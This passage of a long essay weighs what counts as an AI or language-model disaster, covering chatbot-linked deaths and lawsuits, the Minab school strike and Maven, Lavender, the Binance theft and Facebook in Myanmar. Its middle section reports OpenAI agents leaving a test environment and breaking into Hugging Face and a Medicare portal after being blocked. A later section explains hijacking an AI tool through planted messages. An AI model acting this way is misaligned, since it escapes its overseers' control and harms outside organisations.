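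A better argument uses Goedecke's own comparison of AI to the railway. The term "railway disaster" covers accidents with steam, diesel and electric trains, including those caused by collapsed bridges or wrongly set signals rather than a faulty engine. Accidents from before diesel engines still count. If AI is like the railway, a language model is like a new type of engine, and the history of AI disasters should include those involving earlier kinds of AI.

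A defender of the narrow reading can reply that the comparison should start one level higher, with AI compared to transport and the language model to the railway. People had died in shipwrecks and coach accidents for centuries before 1842, but it still makes sense to ask when the first railway disaster happened, because the railway was a new form of transport with its own dangers.

Both comparisons are coherent, and the choice between them depends on how much of the older safety knowledge still applies. Railway engineers could keep their signals and timetables when diesel arrived, but a coachman's experience was of little use on a locomotive. Language models seem to fall in between. Testing before release, keeping logs and giving people the power to intervene all carry over from older systems. Some older systems also had to respond to users in despair. In 2013, Apple's voice assistant Siri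 was referring people who mentioned suicide to a prevention hotline. But a scripted response to a single remark offers limited guidance on how a chatbot should behave over months of intimate conversation.

The broad side's strongest objection is that the narrow label hides earlier deaths. Someone who sees only Goedecke's title will conclude that AI has not yet been involved in anything terrible. His footnote corrects this, but more people see a title than read a footnote. The narrow side fairly replies that any specialised subject leaves things out, and that a history of air crashes doesn't insult people who drowned. But that history has "air" in its title, so readers know what it covers. "Language-model disaster" would make the scope just as clear without implying anything about the people killed by other systems, and the shorter "AI disaster" seems to have no advantage except as a headline.

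### How long until the first disaster

Goedecke's intervals suggest that new technologies have a grace period before their first disaster, and that language models were still in theirs. Each interval is the time between the date the technology began and the date of its first disaster, and both dates depend on definitions.

Language models were available to the public before ChatGPT, which Goedecke's essay wrongly describes as the first. OpenAI released a small version of GPT-2 for anyone to download in February 2019 and began offering access to GPT-3 in June 2020, at first to people on a waiting list. ChatGPT was the first language model that very large numbers of people used. The table gives the years from each starting date to the essay, to the Tumbler Ridge school shooting of February 2026 (a possible first disaster, discussed below) and to early December 2026.

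| Start of the count | To the essay, June 2025 | To Tumbler Ridge, February 2026 | To December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | 6.3 | 7.0 | 7.8 |
| GPT-3, June 2020 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.5 |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 4.0 |

The choice of starting date can more than double the interval to the essay, but it doesn't change the comparison much. Even the longest interval in the table is shorter than the eleven years aviation took, so by Goedecke's standard the lack of a disaster in 2025 was unremarkable whichever model is counted as the first.

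Changing the class of system has a much larger effect, including on Goedecke's railway example. Richard Trevithick ran a steam locomotive on rails in Wales in 1804. In 1815, ten years before Goedecke's railway count begins, the boiler of an experimental locomotive exploded at a colliery in County Durham. It killed more than a dozen people, many of them onlookers, which is about as many as died on the flight to Milan. He can leave out the explosion because the locomotive carried no passengers, just as he can leave out military drones because they are not language models.

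| Class of system | Start | First disaster | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public passenger railways | 1825 | Train to Paris, 1842 | 17 |
| Steam locomotives | 1804 | Colliery explosion, 1815 | 11 |
| Passenger aeroplanes | 1908 | Flight to Milan, 1919 | 11 |
| Airliners with MCAS | 2017 | Lion Air, 2018 | 1.4 |
| AI of any kind | 1956 | USS Vincennes, 1988, if its combat system was AI | 32 |
| AI of any kind | 1956 | Lion Air, 2018, if MCAS was AI and the Vincennes system was not | 62 |
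| AI of any kind | 1956 | Minab, 2026, if AI contributed and neither earlier system was AI | 70 |

The count for AI starts in 1956 because a workshop at Dartmouth College that summer gave the field its name. With that starting year, the "years until the first AI disaster" could be 32, 62 or 70.

Calendar years are also a poor measure of risk. Only a few short railway lines carried passengers in the 1820s, while ChatGPT had tens of millions of users within months. Language models have been used far more without an undisputed disaster than the railways had been by 1842. Goedecke may have wanted the intervals only to make readers uneasy, which they do well, but two examples cannot support a forecast.

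### Deaths linked to chatbots

Goedecke already knew of suicides linked to the chatbot services Character.AI and Chai, and he did not call them a disaster. Far more cases have reached the courts since. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had used ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in August 2025. By September 2026, people had filed more than 40 lawsuits against AI companies over suicides, mass shootings and other harms to chatbot users or the people around them, according to NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). Most of the suits were about ChatGPT. In October, eight American states filed separate suits against OpenAI on a single day (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

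One San Francisco judge now oversees 33 coordinated cases against OpenAI. *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (San Francisco Focal, 2026) reports on the first from the Middle East. In that case, a father alleges that ChatGPT drew his 15-year-old son into dark philosophical conversations and did not alert emergency services when the boy became suicidal. A central question in these cases is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues it is a service, which would protect the company from the stricter rules on defective products.

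These are allegations, and the number of lawsuits doesn't measure the number of deaths, since some plaintiffs are alive and some deaths have never led to a suit. Chatbots have so many users that some would have taken their own lives anyway, so a list of tragic cases cannot show whether chatbots raised the total number of suicides. If they did, the harm would resemble that of thalidomide, the sedative that harmed thousands of babies around 1960. Those births took place one at a time and in many countries, rather than in a single event like a train crash, but people call thalidomide a disaster because the cases had a common cause. The chatbot deaths could be called a disaster for the same reason, but the evidence so far doesn't establish a common cause.

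The Tumbler Ridge shooting is a stronger candidate. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger half-brother at home in a small town in British Columbia. She then went to the local secondary school and killed five students and a staff member before killing herself. The attack, among the worst shootings in Canadian history, injured around two dozen others.

NPR reports that in June 2025, eight months before the shooting, OpenAI's automated systems flagged Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account for "gun violence activity and planning". OpenAI closed the account but did not tell the police. She opened another, which the company says it discovered only after the shooting. Families of seven victims sued in April 2026, and 30 more people who were present sued in September. British Columbia's government has also sued. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's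 chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the province's attorney general complained that the company would not hand over the conversations.

The plaintiffs make two accusations. The first is that OpenAI's investigators wanted to alert the police but others in the company overruled them. OpenAI disputes the plaintiffs' account of how it made the decision, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised to the town for not alerting the police. If this were the whole complaint, it would be a stretch to call the shooting a language-model disaster, because the software detected the danger and people decided not to alert the police.

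The second accusation is that OpenAI, through ChatGPT, aided and abetted the attack. This resembles the AI-encouraged mass shooting that Goedecke named as a possible first disaster, before he decided that language models were not persuasive enough. The evidence may soon be easier to assess. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that on 3 December a federal judge in California ordered most of the chat logs made public and described ChatGPT's responses to Van Rootselaar as a central issue in the cases.

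The killing of eight people in the small town of Tumbler Ridge was certainly a disaster, and it plausibly meets the OECD's draft standard of disrupting a community. ChatGPT was certainly involved in some way, but whether this was a language-model disaster depends on how much it contributed, which nobody has yet publicly established. A similar dispute surrounds the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, two months before Goedecke's essay. The gunman there allegedly asked ChatGPT for advice. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI argues that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone.

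### Agents that broke into other organisations' systems

Agents of the kind Goedecke worried about did get out of control in 2026. In July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that several of its models, including an unreleased prototype, had left an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were looking for the answers to a test of their hacking ability, for which OpenAI had reduced their safeguards.

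The consequences were modest, and nobody was hurt. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but found no evidence of tampering with the company's public models and datasets. OpenAI's review found that its models had also used four accounts at four other services. Fortune (2026) reported that Modal Labs, another technology company, said the agent had reached it too.

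A second breach happened a month earlier, in June 2026, but came to light later. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, after the portal blocked its access to some information. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no sign that it had seen patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", and the prime minister called the breach "obviously unacceptable".

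The political effects were larger than the damage. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a government taskforce, a rapid review, and new momentum for an AI safety law in 2027. According to its timeline, OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, nearly two months after it happened. It did not notify the Australian agency responsible until 10 September, in an email that went unread for a day and a half.

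Neither breach was a disaster by any definition that requires serious harm. Most people who commented on the Hugging Face case treated it as a warning. Otago Daily Times' *Maker of ChatGPT says AI agent went rogue, hacked startup* quotes Greg Casar, a US congressman, calling for new rules to protect people from "absolute disaster", which implies that it had not yet happened. Matt Suiche, an engineer at a security company, was less impressed, saying his firm's agents already got similar results without the newest models.

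Goedecke's prediction has therefore proved only partly right. Agents acted without approval and broke into outside organisations, but they did little harm. Most of the deaths that people attribute to language models involve ordinary chatbots, with a person taking the final step. He expected people to find it hard to blame the model in such cases. He may still be right about the first widely recognised disaster, since people continue to argue about the chatbot deaths and would have less to argue about if an agent shut down a hospital.

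The first language-model disaster could also happen well before anyone recognizes it. A train derailment is obvious to everyone nearby, but a serious failure by an agent could go unnoticed for months. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only by searching back through billions of agent runs.

### When a language model is one part of the system

The narrow reading needs a clear line between language models and other systems, which is becoming harder to draw as engineers increasingly combine the two. Goedecke describes early prototypes of general-purpose robots in which a language model decides what to do and a smaller model of another kind moves the motors. He counts the whole machine as an agent. If such a robot crushed someone's hand because the smaller model misjudged a distance, it would be unclear whether the accident counted under the narrow reading. Maven, the American military's targeting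 software, also combines a language model with many older components.

Even ChatGPT combines a language model with account controls, safety filters and monitoring systems. In the Tumbler Ridge case, one of the main disputes is about what people did after the monitoring had worked.

Suppose a government rebuilt Robodebt today. A language model reads people's payslips, a fixed formula averages their income and calculates a debt, and the language model writes the demand letter. The formula is as wrong as it was in 2015, and hundreds of thousands of people receive demands for money they don't owe. At least three tests could decide whether this was a language-model disaster:

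- Presence: did the system contain a language model? Yes.
- Involvement: did the model's output form part of the chain that led to the harm? Yes, because it wrote the letters.
- Fault: was the language model the part that failed? No, because the formula was wrong and the letters reported its result accurately.

If the model had misread the payslips and the formula had been correct, all three answers would be yes, although the victims would have received much the same letters.

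The presence test is the easiest to apply, but it will probably lose the most usefulness over time. As companies add language models to ordinary software, almost every failure of a large computer system will involve one, and the narrow reading will be nearly as broad as the one it was meant to replace. The fault test keeps the label meaningful, but few cases get the detailed investigation it requires.

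The term "language model" is becoming less precise because many current models also process images and sound. In 2023 Google DeepMind introduced RT-2, a model trained on text and pictures that controls a robot arm by writing out its movements as strings of numbers, just as it would write a sentence. Anyone who limits AI disasters to language models would have to decide whether an injury caused by that arm counts.

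## How much the AI must have contributed

People who agree that a system is AI can still disagree about how much it contributed to the harm. They use four causal tests to judge this.

| Test | Who uses it | Example that passes |
|---|---|---|
| The AI was "implicated" | The AI Incident Database | An AI system writes a cluttered drug chart, and a tired nurse misreads it and gives the wrong dose. |
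| The AI led to the harm "directly or indirectly" | The OECD | An AI forecast makes a hospital order too little blood, and a patient dies in surgery when it runs out. |
| The AI "materially contributed" | California's SB 53, in defining catastrophic risk, and courts in some injury cases | A chatbot and a doctor both tell a patient to wait, and the patient waits too long. |
| The harm would not have occurred without the AI (the "but-for" test) | Courts in most negligence cases | A warehouse robot fails to detect a worker and crushes her. |

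The tests can't quite be ranked from loose to strict. Suppose an AI calendar moves a man's meeting by an hour, so that he is walking past a building site when a crane falls and kills him. He would be alive without the calendar, so the case passes the but-for test, yet hardly anyone would call it an AI accident. Courts exclude such cases by adding a requirement, usually that the harm was of a foreseeable kind.

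The but-for test can also fail when the AI plainly mattered. If two face-recognition systems each match an innocent woman to a robbery, and the police would have arrested her on either match alone, neither system counts as a cause under the test. Courts developed the idea of material contribution for a related problem. In 1956 Britain's House of Lords ruled for a foundry worker who had inhaled harmful dust from two kinds of machine. His employer was at fault for the dust from only one kind, and he couldn't prove that he would have stayed healthy without it. The judges decided it was enough that this dust had made a more than negligible contribution to his illness.

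The but-for test is hard to apply mainly because it requires deciding what would have taken the AI's place. That might be a person doing the same job, an older program, or nothing, if no one would have attempted the job without the AI. The test's result can depend on this choice, as it does for the Minab school.

### How many people died at Minab

The American missile strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh school happened on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran. Reported death tolls range from 156 to 182.

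| Who gives the figure | Dead | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Amnesty International | 156 | 120 |
| UN fact-finding mission | 157 | – |
| Airwars, a group in London that tracks civilian casualties | 157 to 168 | At least 123 |
| Iranian state media, days after the strike | 168 | – |
| Iranian officials, by 11 March | At least 175 | Most |
| Iranian state media, in later reports | 182 | 168 |

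The Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) explains why the counts differ. Iran shut down the internet and kept most foreign journalists out, many of the bodies were unrecognisable, and for months nobody published a list of names. Airwars then used open sources to identify 157 of the dead, of whom 123 were children aged 13 or younger and 34 were adults.

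Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* and other reports count 168 children and 14 adults, which gives the highest figure. State media had earlier given 168 as the total, so someone probably mistook the total for the number of children. The Airwars range seems safest.

### From an old record to a missile

The Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps the American military develop targets, still listed the school as a military site, a mistake that predated the war by years. The building had once been part of a naval base belonging to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, but was fenced off from it between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images reviewed by The New York Times (2026) show that the watchtowers near the building were gone and that it had three public entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls.

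According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times investigation, one analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019 in a digital tool that had no connection to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people entering information by hand. Its automated replacement was years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry.

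People in the military knew the intelligence was old. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, relays a CNN report that the Pentagon's target-development platform carried alerts to re-verify old records. Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets first and had mostly not reached fixed sites like this one. Senior commanders went ahead anyway. Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites two sources who said the reason was "expediency".

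The AI in this account is the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir. Maven combines satellite and drone images, radar signals and intercepted communications into a single picture of the battlefield. It also works out which unit is best placed to hit a target and proposes a route and munitions, according to remarks the Pentagon's chief AI officer made in March, reported in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

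Maven includes Claude, Anthropic's language model, but accounts of what Claude does there differ. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Claude ranks targets by importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike. The New York Times reported that it does not create targets directly but helps intelligence officers find points of interest, and Albergotti describes a tool that scans and summarises documents. Anthropic may not know which account is right, since its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in an interview reported by The Next Web (2026) that the company had no access to information about exactly how the military had used its models.

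Diplomatic talks collapsed shortly before the war, and The New Indian Express, summarising a Bloomberg investigation, reports that staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days. American forces then hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds.

Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders reviewed the Minab target at several stages, and confidence that it was a military site stayed high throughout. The US Central Command team responsible for reducing civilian harm did not review it, because the Pentagon had cut that team from ten people to one. Even working for three full days without sleep, one person checking 1,000 targets would have had just over four minutes for each.

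### Who blamed the AI, and when

People suspected AI almost at once, for reasons largely unrelated to the school. News reports had recently linked Claude to the American capture of Venezuela's president, and Anthropic was in a public dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. In early March, 46 Democratic senators wrote to the Pentagon asking about the strike. On 12 March, more than 120 Democratic members of the House asked whether anyone had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target. Central Command declined to tell The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) whether AI had played a role.

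On 11 March The New York Times reported that investigators had looked into AI models and other data-processing software, but that officials suspected ordinary human error and thought new technology was unlikely to be the cause. A week later Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, said much the same. They explained that the American military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the base at Minab was a fixed site that had probably been on a target list for years. Software that compares old and new satellite images might well have caught the change if a reviewer had asked for a comparison.

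This is good evidence about how the school got onto the list but weaker evidence about why nobody took it off. Overreliance on AI would matter at that later stage. Albergotti's article quotes Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Project Maven, warning that people could come to rely too much on machine outputs and cut short their own review.

Kevin T. Baker had argued in his essay that the focus on a chatbot hid the military's own choices. At a panel in May, transcribed in Boston Review as *Artificial Reason*, he said that talk of Claude also displaced questions about the war itself. He argued that targeting systems are often precise in hitting the targets they are given, but that choosing those targets is a political decision, as is bombing densely populated areas. Baker is probably right that Claude drew attention away from these questions. The question of Claude's role can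 still be answered, but the Pentagon's investigators had not published their findings as of May.

They still haven't, but in September Bloomberg reported that, according to anonymous officials, the internal review had found that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and overreliance on AI all contributed to the strike. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times. This was the first account to give AI a specific part in the failure and to attribute that finding to the military's own investigators.

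Palantir said it was "not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. According to one of Bloomberg's sources, the company has since built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. The new tools suggest that Maven did not do this reliably before, but they don't suggest that Palantir had promised it would.

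Later statements have added little. In October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers intended to delay the review until after the elections at the earliest (carried by The Straits Times as *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). On 23 October David Petraeus, a former CIA director, said at a conference that a human had made the final decision and that AI had helped with the targeting. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) also attributes to Bloomberg the stronger claim that Maven had recommended the school site. This claim needs confirmation, because the fuller summaries of Bloomberg's investigation describe Maven only as helping to combine information and prioritise targets.

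On 24 November an Iranian diplomat told the UN Security Council that the United States had used Maven and Claude to identify targets and provide coordinates. Tehran Times' *The Silicon Valley kill chain* (2026) reports that he relied on published accounts, so his speech is not independent evidence. Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* (2026) noted that the United States had still not acknowledged carrying out the strike.

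### Which tests the Minab strike passes

Minab almost certainly passes the "implicated" test, at least on a loose reading, but so would many other strikes. Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), so any of them that hurt a civilian could count as an AI incident. That may fairly describe a war planned with AI, but it makes the label useless for identifying the strikes in which AI made a difference.

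Whether AI led to the deaths "directly or indirectly" depends on whose account is right. If staff checked less because they trusted Maven, its use led to the deaths indirectly. If Maven only passed along a wrong record that people would have accepted anyway, its role was closer to that of a postal service delivering a letter containing false information. The OECD's wording might cover this second case, but few people would want it to.

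The evidence for a material contribution is stronger than it was in March. A contribution is material if it is more than negligible, and Bloomberg's account lists overreliance on AI among the factors behind the strike. The review could settle this if it is published and explains what staff did differently because they had Maven.

Even the full review may not settle the but-for test, because there is more than one way to imagine the war without Maven. If the military had attacked the same 1,000 targets and people had done all the preparation by hand, the old record would still have been in the database, and hurried staff might well have approved it. A similar mistake happened without AI in 1999, when the CIA gave the military wrong information about a building in Belgrade. Planners assumed that the agency had checked the site, which turned out to be the Chinese embassy, and the bombing killed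 three people. But staff who knew that no software would catch old intelligence might have checked more carefully.

In the other version, the military cannot prepare 1,000 targets in a few days without Maven, so it attacks fewer. The school survives if planners drop the Minab site from the shorter list. But President Trump had made Iran's navy a priority, so planners might have kept a naval base on the list.

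This second version matters beyond the one school, because the main effect of targeting software may be to increase the number of strikes. Evidence from Somalia, where the American military began using Maven in December 2017, is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no sign that AI had reduced civilian harm there. Airwars recorded 64 strikes attributed to American forces and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before Maven arrived, and 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths in the two years after. Deaths per strike rose from about 0.39 to 0.52. At the earlier rate, the later strikes would have killed about 60 people, so the larger number of strikes accounts for roughly two thirds of the increase in deaths. The military also loosened its targeting rules during this period and let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, so Maven may have had little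 to do with the rise.

### Overreliance on software that works

Suppose Bloomberg's account is correct and Maven did everything its designers intended. People trusted it to catch a kind of error it did not catch, and it isn't obvious that this counts as a failure of AI.

Palantir's position is understandable. A smoke alarm that stays silent during a burglary has not malfunctioned, and a homeowner who left the door unlocked because they had one misunderstood what it does.

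Engineers have known for decades that people defer to machines, which is called automation bias. Crootof considers it a primary cause of the USS Vincennes disaster, in which the crew trusted an icon on a screen over data that contradicted it, including the aircraft's size. She concludes that keeping a human in the loop is not a solution by itself. If a system predictably makes its users less careful, tests of the software alone will miss part of its effect. Aviation investigators already accept this reasoning. They criticised Boeing for both the MCAS software and its assumptions about how pilots would respond to it.

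If training courses, manuals or sales presentations led the staff to believe that Maven checked the age of intelligence, the product or the way the military introduced it was at fault. If the staff simply assumed it, the fault lies more with their training and supervision. Nobody has published evidence either way. In both cases it seems reasonable to call the result an AI incident, because the OECD's definition covers the use of a system as well as its malfunction. But it would be wrong to call it an AI malfunction unless new evidence shows that Maven did something it was not designed to do.

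In CNN's account, commanders overrode alerts about old data, which means they were ignoring the software rather than relying on it too much. The two accounts could both be true, because the alerts were in the target-development platform and the misplaced trust was in Maven, and different people may have been involved. But the remedies differ, since better warnings will not help if commanders dismiss them. The AI's share of the blame also shrinks the more weight the ignored alerts deserve.

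Human approval of a strike matters for legal responsibility, but it does not necessarily end the AI's causal role. Defenders of military AI often answer questions about Minab by saying that a human made the final decision, a point that Amodei, Petraeus and the head of Central Command have all stressed. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that a later human act breaks a causal chain if it is free, deliberate and informed. A man who finds a dropped knife and decides to stab someone breaks the chain that leads back to whoever dropped it. The people who approved the Minab strike acted deliberately, but they were badly misinformed and believed they were attacking a naval base. By Hart and Honoré's standard, their approval does not break the chain that leads back to whatever misled them. That was mainly the old record, and AI contributed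 only to the extent that it discouraged people from checking.

### Lavender

Human approval can also mean much less than it did at Minab. *‘Lavender’*, an April 2024 investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and Local Call, drew on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that a system called Lavender analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's population and scored each person from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Early in the war that began in October 2023, it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspects.

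According to these officers, intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found the system right about 90 per cent of the time. The army then allowed officers to treat the system's output much like an order. One source said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, since the militant groups had no women in those roles. At that speed, approving all 37,000 names would have taken about 206 hours of work. If the error rate in the sample held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the names were wrong. The investigation did not establish how many people on the list Israel attacked.

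The Israeli military rejected much of this. It said it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently.

The two accounts give Lavender very different causal roles. If the officers are right, Lavender itself produced the mistaken classification, which nobody has shown Maven did at Minab. A man whom Lavender wrongly marked, and whom a reviewer approved as a target after 20 seconds, would probably have lived without the software, so his death passes the but-for test as well as the looser ones. The reviewer's approval was hardly an informed decision. If the military is right, Lavender was one source among several, and each death would have to be investigated separately to find out whether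 the software had affected the analyst's judgement.

Even the officers did not attribute every death to machine error. Two of them said that the army had at times permitted the killing of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. The military replied that it assesses the expected civilian harm of each strike individually. By the officers' account, a family could die because Lavender had correctly identified a militant living in their building. In that case the AI would have supplied the target, but people would have decided to accept the family's deaths.

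The bombing campaigns in Gaza and Iran are linked more by their speed than by any single error. At the Boston Review panel, Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies automated warfare, said that Israel struck Gaza once every two minutes at the height of its bombing, and that Israel and the United States together struck Iran once every 77 seconds. At those rates, requiring human approval guarantees very little unless the rule also specifies how much time and evidence the reviewer must have.

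### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Record reported in November that the FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking operation. According to Futurism's account of Binance's investigation, the attackers had prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked one of Binance's AI tools. Ori Segal, a security executive quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, thought hijacking the tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

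AI mattered in this theft because the victim had given an AI tool access that the attackers wanted. People discussing AI and crime usually ask whether the criminals used AI, which would have been a misleading question here. The theft passes the "implicated" test, and it passes the OECD's test if the hijacked tool helped the attackers reach the money.

Whether the AI also failed depends on how the attackers hijacked the tool. Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when an outsider tricks it into misusing its legitimate access. A language model is especially vulnerable to this because it reads instructions and ordinary data in the same form and can mistake one for the other. The weakness was in the AI if the attackers fooled the tool with a planted message, but if they stole an employee's password and used the tool as that employee could have, the AI was just another piece of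 software with too much access.

The but-for test is hard to apply for the same reason as at Minab. Without the AI tool, the attackers might have given up, or they might have found another way in. The record of the group the FBI blamed suggests they would have found another way. In February 2025 it stole about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, after compromising the computer of a developer at a company that supplied Bybit's wallet software. That theft did not depend on an AI tool belonging to Bybit. With months to prepare, the group would probably have found another weakness at Binance, though not necessarily one that exposed $6.3 billion.

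## Which kinds of harm count

Everyone agrees that the deaths at Minab and the theft of $6.3 billion from Binance were harms, even though they disagree about what caused them. But many of the harms people blame on recommendation systems, the software that chooses which posts, videos or products each user sees, are hard to measure, date or trace to particular victims. These systems count as AI under the OECD's definition, and billions of people use them.

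### Three separate distinctions

Other people can observe and verify a tangible harm, such as a death, a burned house or lost money, but an intangible harm, such as discrimination or a loss of privacy, is harder to measure. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for ranking AI harms by severity, finds both kinds in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Families lost money, and a refund doesn't undo the unequal treatment they also received from the authorities.

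A harm can also fall on identifiable people or on a society. Harm to society can mean many injuries to people who can't be individually identified, such as extra suicides in a country where most suicides have other causes. It can also mean damage to something that belongs to no individual, such as trust in elections.

The third distinction is between an event, which has a date, and a condition that builds up over years. The examples below show that the three distinctions are independent, although people often assume that events cause tangible harm to named victims and that slow harms are vague and social.

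| Example | Tangible? | Who suffers | Event or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's test car kills Elaine Herzberg | Yes | One identifiable person | Event |
| The Dutch tax authority wrongly accuses parents of fraud | Partly | Thousands of identifiable families | Condition |
| A faked recording of a party leader spreads two days before Slovakia's 2023 election | No | Society | Event |
| Data centres that run AI add to carbon emissions | Yes | Society | Condition |

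### How ranking by engagement can spread incitement

Facebook has far more posts available than any user will read, so software ranks them. In simplified form, ranking by engagement works like this:

1. A model trained on past behaviour estimates how likely the user is to respond to each post in each possible way, for example with a like, a comment or an angry face.
2. The software multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, and adds up the results.
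3. The posts with the highest totals go to the top of the feed.
4. The responses they receive there become data for the next round of estimates.

The Washington Post reported in 2021 that, from 2017, Facebook gave emoji reactions, including the angry face, five times the weight of a like when ranking posts. The real system used many more signals, but a simplified example with invented probabilities shows the effect. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a photograph of a festival and a 1% chance of leaving an emoji. The photograph scores 0.10 × 1 + 0.01 × 5, or 0.15. If the same user has a 4% chance of liking a rumour that a Muslim shopkeeper has attacked a Buddhist girl, and an 8% chance of leaving an emoji, the rumour scores 0.04 × 1 + 0.08 × 5, or 0.44. The user is about equally likely to respond to either post, but the rumour scores nearly three times as high, even if nobody at the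 company wants that result.

People who write posts also adapt. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) cites research in which users who received positive feedback for expressing moral outrage later expressed more of it. The research measured what people wrote, which may differ from how angry they felt.

### Facebook in Myanmar

In August 2017, after Rohingya militants attacked police posts, Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. A fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council considered an estimate of 10,000 deaths conservative. Euronews (2018) reported that the mission took the unusual step of naming the army's commander-in-chief and five other generals as the main alleged perpetrators.

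Three investigations also examined Facebook, including a UN mission on Myanmar. In its August 2018 report, the mission called the role of social media "significant" and Facebook a "useful instrument" for people spreading hate in a country where, for most users, Facebook was the internet. Opinio Juris' *‘The Role of Social Media is Significant’* (2018) points out that the report sets this within decades of discrimination and abuse. In March, the mission's chair had gone further and called the role "determining", according to TIME's *U.N. Fact Finders Say Facebook Played a ‘Determining’ Role in Violence*. The mission said in its report that an independent examination was still needed of how far posts had led to violence, and regretted that Facebook could not supply data on hate speech in Myanmar.

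Facebook commissioned the second investigation from BSR, a corporate responsibility consultancy, and published it in November 2018. BSR found that people had used the platform to incite violence offline and that the company had not done enough to prevent it. In a commentary carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Our human rights impact assessment of Facebook in Myanmar*, BSR praised the company for releasing the assessment without redactions. The assessment dealt mainly with what people posted and how Facebook moderated it, and much less with how Facebook ranked it.

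Amnesty International focused on ranking in *The Social Atrocity* (2022). It concluded that Facebook's algorithms had actively amplified hatred of the Rohingya and that Meta, Facebook's owner, had substantially contributed to the atrocities against them. Amnesty interviewed Rohingya refugees and used internal documents that the former employee Frances Haugen had made public. In one, staff wrote that features such as recommendations and optimising for engagement were a significant reason hate speech flourished on the platform. According to another, more than 70% of the views of a video of Ashin Wirathu, a monk known for anti-Muslim speeches, came from Facebook suggesting it to people who had been watching something else.

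That last figure is the most direct evidence about ranking in Myanmar, but it dates from 2020, three years after the massacres. Studies elsewhere support parts of the causal chain. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli and colleagues, 2025) found that Twitter's ranking showed people more angry and hostile political posts than a chronological feed would have. *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (Müller and Schwarz, 2021) found that anti-refugee posts in Germany predicted more attacks on refugees in places with heavy Facebook use, and that the link disappeared during internet outages. That is good evidence that social media can contribute to violence, but it doesn't separate the effect of ranking from everything else on Facebook.

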